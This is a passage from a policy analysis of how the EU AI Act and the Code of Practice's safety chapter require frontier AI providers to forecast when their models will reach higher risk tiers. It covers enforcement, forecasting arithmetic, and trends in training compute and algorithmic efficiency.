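# Using forecasts of AI capability trends in the systemic risk analysis of frontier models

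## Systemic risk duties and the trends that can be forecast

Forecasts of AI capability trends are estimates of what AI models will be able to do at a later date. Analysts make them by projecting the past pace of improvement forward or by asking experts for their judgement. The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, requires companies that develop the most capable models to analyse the large-scale harm those models could cause. Companies that have signed the safety part of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice have also agreed to forecast when their models will reach higher levels of risk. The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

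### Which models carry systemic risk

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. Its provider is the company that develops it and places it on the EU market. CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, puts the lower boundary of the category at 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) of training compute, which is the total number of basic arithmetic steps used to train a model.

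Stricter rules apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The definition reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* ties systemic risk to a model's "high-impact capabilities". The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches so many users or because it harms, or could foreseeably harm, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of products that depend on the model.

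According to the consolidated law in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into the category if technical tools, including benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities. It also qualifies if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capability is hard to measure, the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower boundary, has high-impact capabilities.

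In July 2025 CSET counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models over that threshold, so OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic crossed it some time ago. A smaller developer may not have crossed it yet, and the Act gives it a modest forecasting duty. Under recital 112, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a provider must notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, at the latest two weeks after a model meets the threshold or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so a provider can usually work out whether its model will meet the threshold before the run ends.

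### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models. As CSET summarises them, providers must:

- run evaluations of their models that help to uncover systemic risks and reduce them;
- assess whatever systemic risks the models might pose, and limit them;
- keep a record of serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- keep the models secure, both physically and against cyber attack.

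The duty to assess risks applies earliest. As worded in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, it includes risks that stem from a model's development, so a provider cannot wait until the model is finished to consider them.

The Act largely leaves open how to do all this, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, fills the gap. Independent experts wrote the Code in consultation with many interested parties. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is the one that matters here, and it is relevant only to providers of systemic-risk models.

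Providers that follow the chapter keep two main documents. The Framework sets out how the company assesses and limits systemic risk across all its models, and the Model Report justifies the decision to release a particular one. Every provider must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over AI; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must compare its findings with risk tiers that it defined beforehand in terms of measurable capabilities, and it may release the model only if all the risks are acceptable. The Framework must also include an estimate of when the company's models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. CSET notes that the provider itself decides how much risk is acceptable. Still, fixing the criteria in advance at least makes it harder to relax them just before a launch.

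Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board of member states have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The European Commission (2025) focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code. Other providers must show compliance by other means, for instance by analysing the gaps between their measures and the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. A signatory may withdraw at any time and so drop the explicit commitment to forecast, but the Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to assess that risk.

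The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 signatories in April 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, which had said in 2025 that it would not sign, was absent, as were the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. The number of companies that must produce timeline estimates is probably closer to ten than to thirty, since many of the signatories are small and the safety chapter is optional for a company that neither has nor plans a systemic-risk model.

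### What the Commission can enforce

Since August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand information and documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, and order corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, as it does for the large developers. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

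*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) sets out the detailed procedure. The Commission may request access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves) and to everything the provider's own employees can access. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can keep a model off the market based on an apparent infringement, before it opens formal proceedings. A provider whose model reaches a higher level of risk without the matching safeguards could therefore have the model barred from the market immediately and be fined months later.

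The first formal step was a round of information requests. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the letters to 24 August and says that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about Article 55. A law firm article on Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, gives the date as 29 August, which cannot be right for the whole round because Borak's report appeared three days earlier. The same article describes the requests as a preliminary tool that comes before any formal case. A provider that ignores a request or answers it misleadingly still risks the maximum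 fine.

### What a test of a finished model leaves open

Most of the evidence in a Model Report comes from tests. Evaluators give the model hard questions, attack it, or measure how much it helps a person with a dangerous task. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) treats such evaluations as integral to a model's whole life. Forecasts cannot replace them, because a provider has to test the model it is about to release to know whether it can help an amateur make a pathogen.

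But a test result describes the model on the day and under the conditions of the test. It can be too low, because the evaluators did not draw out everything the model could do. It can also go out of date while the model is in service, as users find better prompts and connect the model to new tools. Signatories have to allow for both possibilities in their safety margins, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A test of today's model also does not show when the next one will arrive.

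The missing date matters because safeguards take time. A company cannot protect its model weights against a well-equipped intruder within a week of a worrying test. When the Code came out, the AI Office said that signatories might need time to put the measures in place, gave cybersecurity as an example, and promised not to treat an incomplete start as a breach. Suppose that a security upgrade takes nine months. If the provider waits to test the finished model before starting work, the upgrade will be ready nine months after the model. The Code rules out releasing the model without adequate protection, so the provider must hold it back until then. If it had started the upgrade nine months earlier, based on a forecast, it would have avoided the delay.

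A provider's plans, budget and early results from its current training run are surely a better guide to the training compute of its next model than any trend in public data. That is less true of capabilities, which developers often discover only after training. Regulators and independent experts who cannot see this information can use public trends to check a company's estimate, if they get to see the estimate. They may not, because signatories have to publish only summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

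### Compute, benchmark scores and time horizons

Training compute is the trend most directly tied to the law, because the 10^25 threshold is set in floating-point operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies the trajectory of AI, estimates the compute used to train notable models and publishes growth rates. But compute is an input, and better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to amend the threshold when algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make that necessary.

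Benchmarks measure a model's output on a fixed set of questions or tasks with a marking scheme. The score is usually the percentage the model gets right. Epoch AI collects these scores too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs its own tests of leading models and publishes findings on abilities, such as hacking, that bear directly on the Code's four risks.

A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated rate of success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, publishes the best-known series of time horizon estimates. A horizon is easier to picture than a benchmark score because it is measured in working time, but it gives little information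 about which tasks the model fails.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks specialists, and forecasters with a strong record of accurate predictions, what they expect and how sure they are. These respondents can consider factors that no fitted curve includes, such as a chip shortage or a change in the law.

### From a doubling time to a date

Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time. Money at a fixed rate of compound interest grows this way. The doubling time is the time the quantity takes to double, and it stays the same however large the quantity gets. A quantity that quadruples every year has a doubling time of six months.

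To extrapolate is to extend a pattern beyond the data that revealed it. With exponential growth the calculation is short. If T is the doubling time, then after a time t the quantity will have doubled t/T times, so its value will be the present value × 2^(t/T). Setting that equal to a target and solving for t gives

t = T × log2(target / present value)

The logarithm to base 2 is simply the number of doublings between the present value and the target.

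In an invented example, the AI Office is watching a young company whose largest model took 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP to train and whose training compute has been doubling every six months. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP is eight times higher, or three doublings away. At that rate, the company would reach it in 18 months.

The formula also shows how errors in its inputs shift the forecast date. An error of a factor of two in the starting point or the target always shifts the date by exactly one doubling time. If the company's model really took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the estimate, only two doublings remain and the crossing is 12 months away instead of 18. The effect of an error in the doubling time T grows with the number of doublings remaining. If T is really nine months, the crossing is 27 months away, a delay of nine months. With six doublings to go, the same error would delay it by 18 months.

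Analysts estimate T from data points that scatter around the fitted line, so they usually report a range with it, such as a 95% confidence interval of five to eight months. In the example, that range would put the crossing between 15 and 24 months away. The 95% means that if analysts could repeat the whole exercise many times on fresh data, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true value. Such an interval usually reflects only the scatter in the data and not the chance that the trend itself will speed up or slow down, which may well be the larger uncertainty in a two-year forecast.

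A probability distribution can include that chance because it assigns probabilities across all the possible dates. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance that the company crosses the threshold within a year, 50% within 18 months and 90% within four years, leaving 10% for later or never. Another forecaster could agree on the 18-month figure but give a very different probability for the first year. A provider needs that first-year probability to decide when to start work on its safeguards.

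Raw benchmark scores do not fit the doubling-time formula because they have a maximum. A model that gets 60% of the answers right cannot double its score, and scores rise more slowly near the maximum even if the underlying ability is still growing. Compute and time horizons have no such maximum, so a doubling time can at least be a reasonable starting point for forecasting them.

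## Where the Code of Practice calls for forecasts

About a dozen provisions of the Safety and Security chapter require or encourage signatories to look ahead, but only one obliges them to estimate a date. The final text of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, opens with recitals, followed by ten commitments, each divided into measures, and then a glossary and appendices.

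How binding each provision is depends on its wording. In the measures, signatories state what they "will" do, and the AI Office can hold them to it. In the recitals, they only "recognise" principles, which guide the interpretation of the measures. Where a measure lists methods after "such as" or "e.g.", signatories may choose others. Under the glossary, items listed after "including" are the minimum. Even full adherence to the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

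| Provision | Question for the provider | Document | Time span | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recital (g) | Where are adoption and development trends leading? | None named | Open | Guides interpretation |
| Measure 1.1(2)(c) | When will we have a model above our highest tier so far? | Framework | Until the next tier | Express duty to forecast |
| Measure 1.3 | Will our Framework still suit the way we develop and release models? | Framework assessment | Next 12 months | Duty, at least yearly |
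| Measure 3.1(6) | Where are compute, efficiency, data and energy use heading? | Results go in the Model Report | Open | Optional method |
| Measures 3.3 and 3.4 | How could harm come about, how likely is it and how severe? | Model Report | Open | Duty to use whatever evidence the provider gathered |
| Measure 3.5 | What does real-world use reveal about the next tier? | Feeds the Framework | From release to retirement | Best efforts |
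| Measure 4.1 | How much could the risk change after the assessment? | Model Report | Open | Duty; provider sets the size of the margin |
| Measure 4.2 | Will the risk soon be unacceptable? | Model Report explains the decision | "Soon" | Duty to act first |
| Measure 6.1 | Which attackers must our security withstand, given expected capabilities? | Model Report | Open | Duty |
| Measure 7.2(2) | What could undo our case for release? | Model Report | Foreseeable future | Duty |
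| Measure 7.3(4) | How will we develop the model, and how may later ones differ? | Model Report | Six months for the development plans | Duty, in outline |
| Measure 7.5 | Does this model change the wider risk picture? | Model Report | Open | Duty; scaling laws are one example |
| Measure 10.1 | How did we reach our decisions? | Records for the AI Office on request | Ongoing | Duty |

### The estimate of when the next tier will arrive

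For each systemic risk for which a signatory has defined tiers, Measure 1.1(2)(c) requires it to estimate when it "reasonably foresees" having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate goes in the Framework, so it concerns the signatory's whole line of models.

A company needs at least four such estimates, because signatories must use tiers for the four risks that every provider must examine. They may use other criteria for some other risks. The tiers must include at least one that the model under assessment has not reached, so even a company's most capable model has a tier above it to forecast.

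If a company defines three tiers for cyber offence and its best model is in the first, it must estimate when it will have a model in the second. It does not have to give an estimate for the third, even if it thinks its next model might skip the second. When a model reaches the second tier, the company must replace its estimate with one for the third.

The duty refers to having a model, so a company can apparently reach the date with a model it uses only internally. The glossary also counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the model, and tiers rest mainly on capabilities. A company can therefore hardly justify a later date by arguing that filters will keep ordinary users from dangerous capabilities.

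Signatories may give their estimates as time ranges or probability distributions, and they may draw on forecasts they produce with other providers. They must justify each estimate, stating at least the underlying assumptions and uncertainties, so "2027 to 2028" alone would not be enough. METR's (2025) example framework, which is based mainly on the chapter, has a separate heading for "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

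A company new to the rules must approve its Framework internally within four weeks of notifying the Commission about its model, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. The notification is due within two weeks of the company learning that it will cross the compute threshold, so the first estimates could be due about six weeks after it learns this. The company must give the AI Office access to the unredacted Framework within five business days of approving it.

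After that, signatories must keep the Framework up to date. They must formally assess it every 12 months after releasing the model, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think that it no longer works or that they are no longer following it. The assessment must consider how the company expects to develop, release and use its models over the next 12 months. Every update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. If a company moves an estimate from 2029 to 2027, the AI Office can see the change and the reason for it.

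### Trends as evidence about a risk

Timeline estimates concern a company's own models. The chapter treats forecasts of general trends separately, as model-independent information, meaning evidence that does not depend on any one model. Measure 3.1 requires signatories to gather such information for each systemic risk but lets them choose the method. Forecasting is one of eight examples it lists, alongside literature reviews, market analyses, incident data and expert panels. The suggested subjects for forecasts are algorithmic efficiency, compute use, data availability and energy use.

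A signatory can therefore comply with Measure 3.1 without forecasting any trend. It could read the literature, compare its model with those of competitors and interview a few biologists. It could also base its timeline estimates on its own training plans and test results. No provision requires it to use public trends in compute or benchmark scores.

In recital (g), by contrast, signatories recognise that they should take into account the extrapolation of "current adoption rates and research and development trajectories" when they identify systemic risks. The recital bases this on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of complete scientific data is not a reason to ignore a serious risk. The recital matters most at the start, when a provider decides which risks to examine beyond the compulsory four. A provider that considered only what its current model can do would have trouble showing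 that it had read the measures in light of the recital.

Providers must use the information they gather under Measure 3.1, including forecasts, to inform the design of model evaluations. They must also take it into account in risk modelling under Measure 3.3, which means working out the paths by which harm could occur. For instance, a provider might model criminal groups running their own copies of a model. A forecast that computing costs will halve each year would raise its estimate of how many groups could afford to do so. Under Measure 3.4, the provider must also take the information into account when estimating the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate", so a quantitative forecast may be reflected in the Model Report only as a one-word rating.

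A weakness of this arrangement is that a company expecting an unwelcome forecast can choose a different method under Measure 3.1, so that the duty to take the forecast into account never arises. The AI Office could object that the evidence lacked the required breadth and depth for the risk, but it would have to make that case separately for each risk.

Under Measure 3.5, signatories also promise "best efforts" to collect information after release that helps them produce timeline estimates. Possible methods include user feedback, public leaderboards and searches of software repositories for patterns of use. If users get a released model to do week-long tasks that it failed in the laboratory, the company learns that its next tier may be closer than it thought. On 17 July 2026 the AI Office discussed with signatories how data on real-world use could support monitoring and risk assessments, according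 to *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, a report by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy.

### Expected changes and the decision to release

Measure 4.1 requires signatories to add a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must reflect possible changes in the sources of the risk, such as "capability improvements after the time of assessment". A forecast is one way to estimate those improvements, although the measure does not specify how to estimate them or how large the margin should be.

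The same measure lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among the uncertainties that may enter the margin. This is the closest the chapter comes to requiring providers to learn from their past errors. If a company's last three assessments each underestimated what users would achieve within six months, it has good reason to widen the next margin. But the phrase follows an "e.g.", so it is only an example. It also refers to risk assessments, and a provider could plausibly argue that a timeline estimate in the Framework is not a risk assessment.

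Under Measure 4.2, a signatory must take measures before going ahead if a risk is unacceptable now or if it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon be unacceptable. For example, a company might plan to connect its model to laboratory equipment in three months and expect the connection to take biological risk over its limit. Even if the model passes today, the company would have to restrict it or add safeguards, and then repeat the risk assessment, before proceeding. Because the measure covers development as well as release and use, a forecast could in principle halt a training run.

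Nobody has defined "soon", but the chapter's other time spans are a hint. Signatories look 12 months ahead in the Framework assessment and six months ahead in the Model Report. A sensible minimum would be the time a company needs to put the missing safeguards in place.

Under Measure 6.1, signatories must also consider the current and expected capabilities of their models when they set a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers their defences must withstand. At a minimum, the goal must cover outside attackers whom the glossary describes as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. If a company expects its next model to be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, it should plan for attackers with far greater resources. Signatories may introduce the defences in stages as capabilities increase, so a forecast can help them decide when each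 stage has to be ready.

The forecast required by Appendix 3.3 is about safeguards rather than the model. Evaluators must consider the probability that the effectiveness of safety mitigations will change, for example because attackers find a way round a filter.

### The outlook in each Model Report

The Model Report must justify the release and, under Measure 7.2, list the reasonably foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. For example, outside researchers might show a much higher success rate on a hacking test with new tools. If a listed condition occurs, the signatory should update the report. This kind of forecast does not need a date, because the signatory only has to identify the condition and watch for it.

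Measure 7.3(4) requires the signatory to describe the techniques and assets it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months, including other AI models. The signatory must also describe how future versions and more advanced models may differ in capabilities and propensities, and any new safeguards it plans for them. This is close to a short-range capability forecast, but the description only has to be "high-level" and doesn't have to include probabilities or a link to the risk tiers.

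The AI Office also needs information about material changes to the systemic risk landscape, which Measure 7.5 covers, giving scaling laws as an example. A scaling law is a systematic relationship between an input, such as compute or data, and a model's performance. If a company discovers one that points to a new way of improving models, other developers may soon use the same method, and forecasts across the industry could become out of date.

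Signatories must give the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities have not changed. If the AI Office considers that a signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory may submit an interim report first and deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. The interim report must include the foreseeable conditions and updates on the risk landscape, but it can omit the outlook on future models.

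Under Measure 10.1, signatories must keep records of the processes and key decisions in their risk assessment and be ready to give them to the AI Office on request. These records would presumably include any forecast that influenced a release decision, although the measure does not mention forecasts.

### From the first draft to the final text

The European Commission announced the first of three drafts of the Code on 14 November 2024 (*Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). That draft already contained a commitment to "best effort estimates" of timelines and treated trend forecasts as a type of evidence. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin quoted a draft passage on "model-agnostic" evidence that named algorithmic efficiency, compute use and energy use as trends to forecast.

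The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024), which followed on 19 December, included a separate measure on forecasting and required more than the final text does. Signatories would have had to estimate timelines for every tier they had not yet reached, with a target of 100% coverage. They would also have had to describe intermediary milestones, meaning changes in quantitative indicators that they expected before a model reached a tier.

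The second draft also would have had signatories assess risks before a final training run, with a focus on "preparation, forecasting and security mitigations". During the run, they would have reassessed those risks at fixed milestones, such as every two- to four-fold increase in effective compute (usually understood as compute adjusted for algorithmic improvements). In the final text, signatories choose their own trigger points for lighter tests and justify them in the Framework.

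CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates the third draft to 11 March 2025. The European Commission presented it as a more streamlined version. It had 16 commitments on safety and security, compared with 19 in the second draft and ten in the final text.

In the final version of July 2025, forecasting is one sub-point of Measure 1.1 instead of a separate measure. Companies must forecast only the next tier, and the intermediary milestones and numerical targets are gone. But they must now justify the estimate and state the underlying assumptions, whereas the second draft required them only to give its uncertainty. "Best-effort estimates" of when a company "expects" to reach a tier became estimates of when it "reasonably foresees" doing so, and "best efforts" now applies only to the monitoring used to make the estimates. The recital on extrapolation is also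 weaker. In the second draft, signatories "will take" trends into account, but in the final version they only recognise that trends "should be taken" into account.

The loss of the milestones probably matters most. With them, a company might have written that it expected a certain hacking score to pass 60% about a year before its model reached the next tier. Anyone with access to the Framework could have checked that prediction early. Without them, if a company estimates that its model will reach the next tier in 2029, the AI Office may not find out that the estimate is wrong until then.

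### What "reasonably foresee" could demand

The chapter does not define the phrase. On one reading, it sets an objective standard, so the estimate must be one that a careful company with the same information could have reached. The drafters' move away from what a company merely "expects" supports this reading, as does recital (i), under which signatories are to interpret the measures in light of their purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. On this reading, a company that has already booked ten times more compute for a training run next spring could not submit an estimate that assumes no growth. A company would also need a good explanation for estimating a date years later than public trends suggest.

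A company that is very unsure can give a wide distribution instead of leaving the date out. The clause allows probability distributions and requires signatories to explain their uncertainties, and both provisions would be unnecessary if uncertainty were a reason to give no estimate. This makes it hard to read the clause as requiring estimates only of what a company can foresee with some confidence. Under that reading, a company could omit the date by saying that nothing beyond the next year is reasonably foreseeable.

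Even on the stricter reading, the text specifies no accuracy standard, method or minimum confidence level, and it does not require a company to compare its old estimates with what happened. A range of "two to 15 years" with a paragraph of reasons could satisfy the wording and still be useless for planning a security upgrade.

The strongest argument for a higher standard is that the Framework as a whole must be "state-of-the-art", which the glossary sets above accepted best practice. The AI Office could argue that this requirement covers the estimates in the Framework. A provider could reply that Measures 3.3 and 3.4 expressly require state-of-the-art methods for modelling and estimating risk, while the clause on timelines does not. No official decision has settled the question, and the answer may depend on whether good forecasting practice becomes common enough for the AI Office to cite.

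A wrong forecast is probably not a breach in itself. In recital (d), signatories recognise that the AI Office will understand information about future developments as subject to change. EU confidentiality rules also protect what they submit. Tolerating wrong forecasts seems right, since a company that feared a penalty for every missed date would give the widest range it could defend. The AI Office has firmer grounds for finding a breach if a company gives no reasons, leaves an outdated estimate in place or submits a date that its own internal plans contradict.

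### US state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, is the closest American counterpart. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to review it at least once a year. But it has no equivalent of Measure 1.1(2)(c), so developers do not have to estimate when their models will have a dangerous capability. New York's RAISE Act, after its amendments, largely follows SB 53 and does not require such estimates either. A company that operates in both the EU and the US can include an estimate in a single framework for all its regulators, but of these three regimes only the EU Code requires the estimate.

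## Forecasting compute and algorithmic efficiency

Measure 3.1 of the Code suggests forecasting four trends, including compute use and algorithmic efficiency (how little compute it takes to reach a given level of performance). Forecasting either one requires past values, which most leading developers do not publish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission, reports that among the companies that had released models trained to reason step by step, only the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shared details of its methods and compute.

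### Estimating compute from outside

Analysts have two common ways to calculate training compute, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer both to providers. The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the number of seconds they run, H each chip's peak operations per second, and U the average share of that peak they achieve. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's H100. That chip has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, so at 50% utilisation the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

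The architecture method counts the operations directly. For many large language models the result is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, which gives the factor of six. A model with 100 billion parameters would cross 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The formula overstates the compute of models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as many recent ones do.

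A provider can read all these quantities from its own records, but outsiders such as Epoch AI have to infer them from announcements, press reports and release dates. Suppose a company announces a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips and releases a model some months later. An analyst who assumes that training took 60 to 120 days at 30% to 50% utilisation will estimate between 1.5 × 10^26 and 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The top of that range is more than three times the bottom, and at its recent pace frontier training compute takes about nine months to grow by that much.

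If a company has not revealed its hardware either, analysts can estimate the model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute they know. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators use this comparison to find companies that crossed the threshold without reporting it. But compute estimated from scores cannot be used as evidence that compute predicts scores.

### Growth of about 5x a year

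Epoch AI measures compute growth by selecting the models that used the most compute and fitting a trend to the logarithm of their compute over time. The 2026 edition of its *Trends in AI* gives a growth rate for frontier language models of 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year since 2020. That is 5x a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months, and about 10,000x over the period.

Epoch AI puts the 90% confidence interval for growth in training compute at 4x to 6x a year. Compounded over three years, this interval widens to 64x to 216x, around a central value of 125x. The growth rate has been fairly stable. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* reports growth of 4x to 5x a year from 2010 to May 2024. In a related analysis, Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference in the growth rate when it used the top five, ten or fifteen models.

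Errors in estimates of individual models' training compute affect the growth rate less than the level. If outsiders overestimate every model's compute by a factor of two, the trend line shifts up but keeps its slope. The slope is wrong only if the error changes over time, which is possible because companies have become more secretive. A projection could start from the largest training run that Epoch AI lists, xAI's Grok 4 from 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though some 2026 models may well have used more.

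### Chips, power and money

Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5x a year, down from about 6x in 2023. If the largest training run grows 5x a year, its share of new chips doubles every year and is eight times larger after three years. Because a single run uses a small part of the world's stock of chips, developers can keep this up for a while, but not indefinitely. If the share stayed constant, the largest run's compute would grow about 16x in three years instead of 125x.

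Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, which considers runs much longer than a year unlikely under current conditions. The same analysis estimates that run length is growing by about 1.4x a year. If it stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute growth would drop to between 3x and 3.6x a year, depending on whether one uses the one-third share or the 1.4x rate. Developers could compensate by building bigger clusters faster or by training across several sites, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5.

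Power supply and construction time limit the size of those sites. The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough to power about a million American homes. Epoch AI estimates that one takes about two years to build, so most of the largest sites that will be available in 2028 are already publicly known. The largest known site today, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

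These figures allow a rough check of the trend. If training compute grows 5x a year from Grok 4 in mid-2025, a run in mid-2028 would use about 6 × 10^28 FLOP. All of Hyperion, at 50% utilisation, would need about 13 months to complete it. At 4x a year, the run would be half that size and take under seven months. Growth of 5x a year therefore probably belongs in the upper half of the forecast range for 2028, even though Epoch AI thinks current trends can continue through 2030.

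Cost is the other constraint. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0x to 3.1x. Epoch AI's current figure is 3.5x. Chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, far too little to offset 5x annual growth in compute. A company that now spends $100 million on a run would spend $4.3 billion on a run in three years' time if costs grew 3.5x a year, or $1.4 billion if they grew 2.4x. Only a few companies can afford the larger sum, and only while investors believe the model will earn it back.

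### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure than compute because no one can observe it directly. The usual method is to fix a level of capability, find the model that had reached it with the least training compute by each date, and fit a trend line to those compute figures. If the first model to reach the level used 10^25 FLOP and the record a year later was 2 × 10^24, efficiency improved 5x in that year.

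The standard estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, who found in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had fallen by about 3x a year. Their data covered 2012 to 2023 and focused on pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. In December 2025 they published a new estimate of about 6x a year, with a range of 1x (no improvement) to 50x.

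Also in December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a much higher figure. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on a composite index of benchmarks, for models from 2023 to 2025. It estimates a separate rate of improvement for each capability level. The median was 16x a year, and an average weighted towards the levels the author trusted most was about 60x. The author forecast 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

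Much of the gap comes from differences in what each estimate includes. MIRI included post-training, the later phase in which developers refine a model with examples, feedback and reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for good results). It also measured catch-up progress, the rate at which followers can reproduce an existing capability. Frontier progress, the gain from better algorithms in the largest training runs, is probably slower, because followers can copy published methods and train small models on the answers of large ones (distillation). The compute spent on the large model usually isn't counted in the small model's total.

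The data and the tests also leave room for error. Each capability level has only a few record holders, and outsiders have estimated the compute of most of them. If the true rate over two years is 16x a year, a threefold error in the estimate for the last model could make the measured rate as low as 9x or as high as 28x. Newer models may also score better because their developers tuned them for the benchmarks, or because they use more compute to answer each question. Still, few specialists would now defend 3x for catch-up progress. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, agreed in an online discussion of the MIRI estimate that 3x was too low.

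The table shows how much compute a model would need in three years to match one that takes 10^25 FLOP today, if each rate held.

| Efficiency gain per year | Basis | Gain over three years | Compute needed in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 27x | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | 216x | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 16x | MIRI, median | about 4,100x | 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP |
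| 60x | MIRI, weighted average | 216,000x | 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP |

If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, training the future model would still take more than 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's rough lower boundary for general-purpose models. At 6x a year, it would take less. At 60x, a single H100 chip could train the model in about a day, which is hard to believe. MIRI forecast only one year ahead, so its highest rate should not be extended to three years.

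The efficiency rate a provider uses should depend on the risk it is analysing. To estimate when its own next model will reach a higher tier, it needs the frontier rate. Multiplying 5x compute growth by 3x efficiency gives 15x a year in effective compute, or about 3,400x over three years. With 6x efficiency, the three-year total is 27,000x. To estimate when criminals could train something as capable as today's best model, the provider needs the catch-up rate. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* gives separate evidence that catch-up is fast, since capabilities that first appear at the frontier are likely to be widely available in open models within a year. Multiplying the growth of the largest runs by a catch-up rate would confuse the two questions and give a date that is far too early.

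### Knowing that a model will cross the legal threshold

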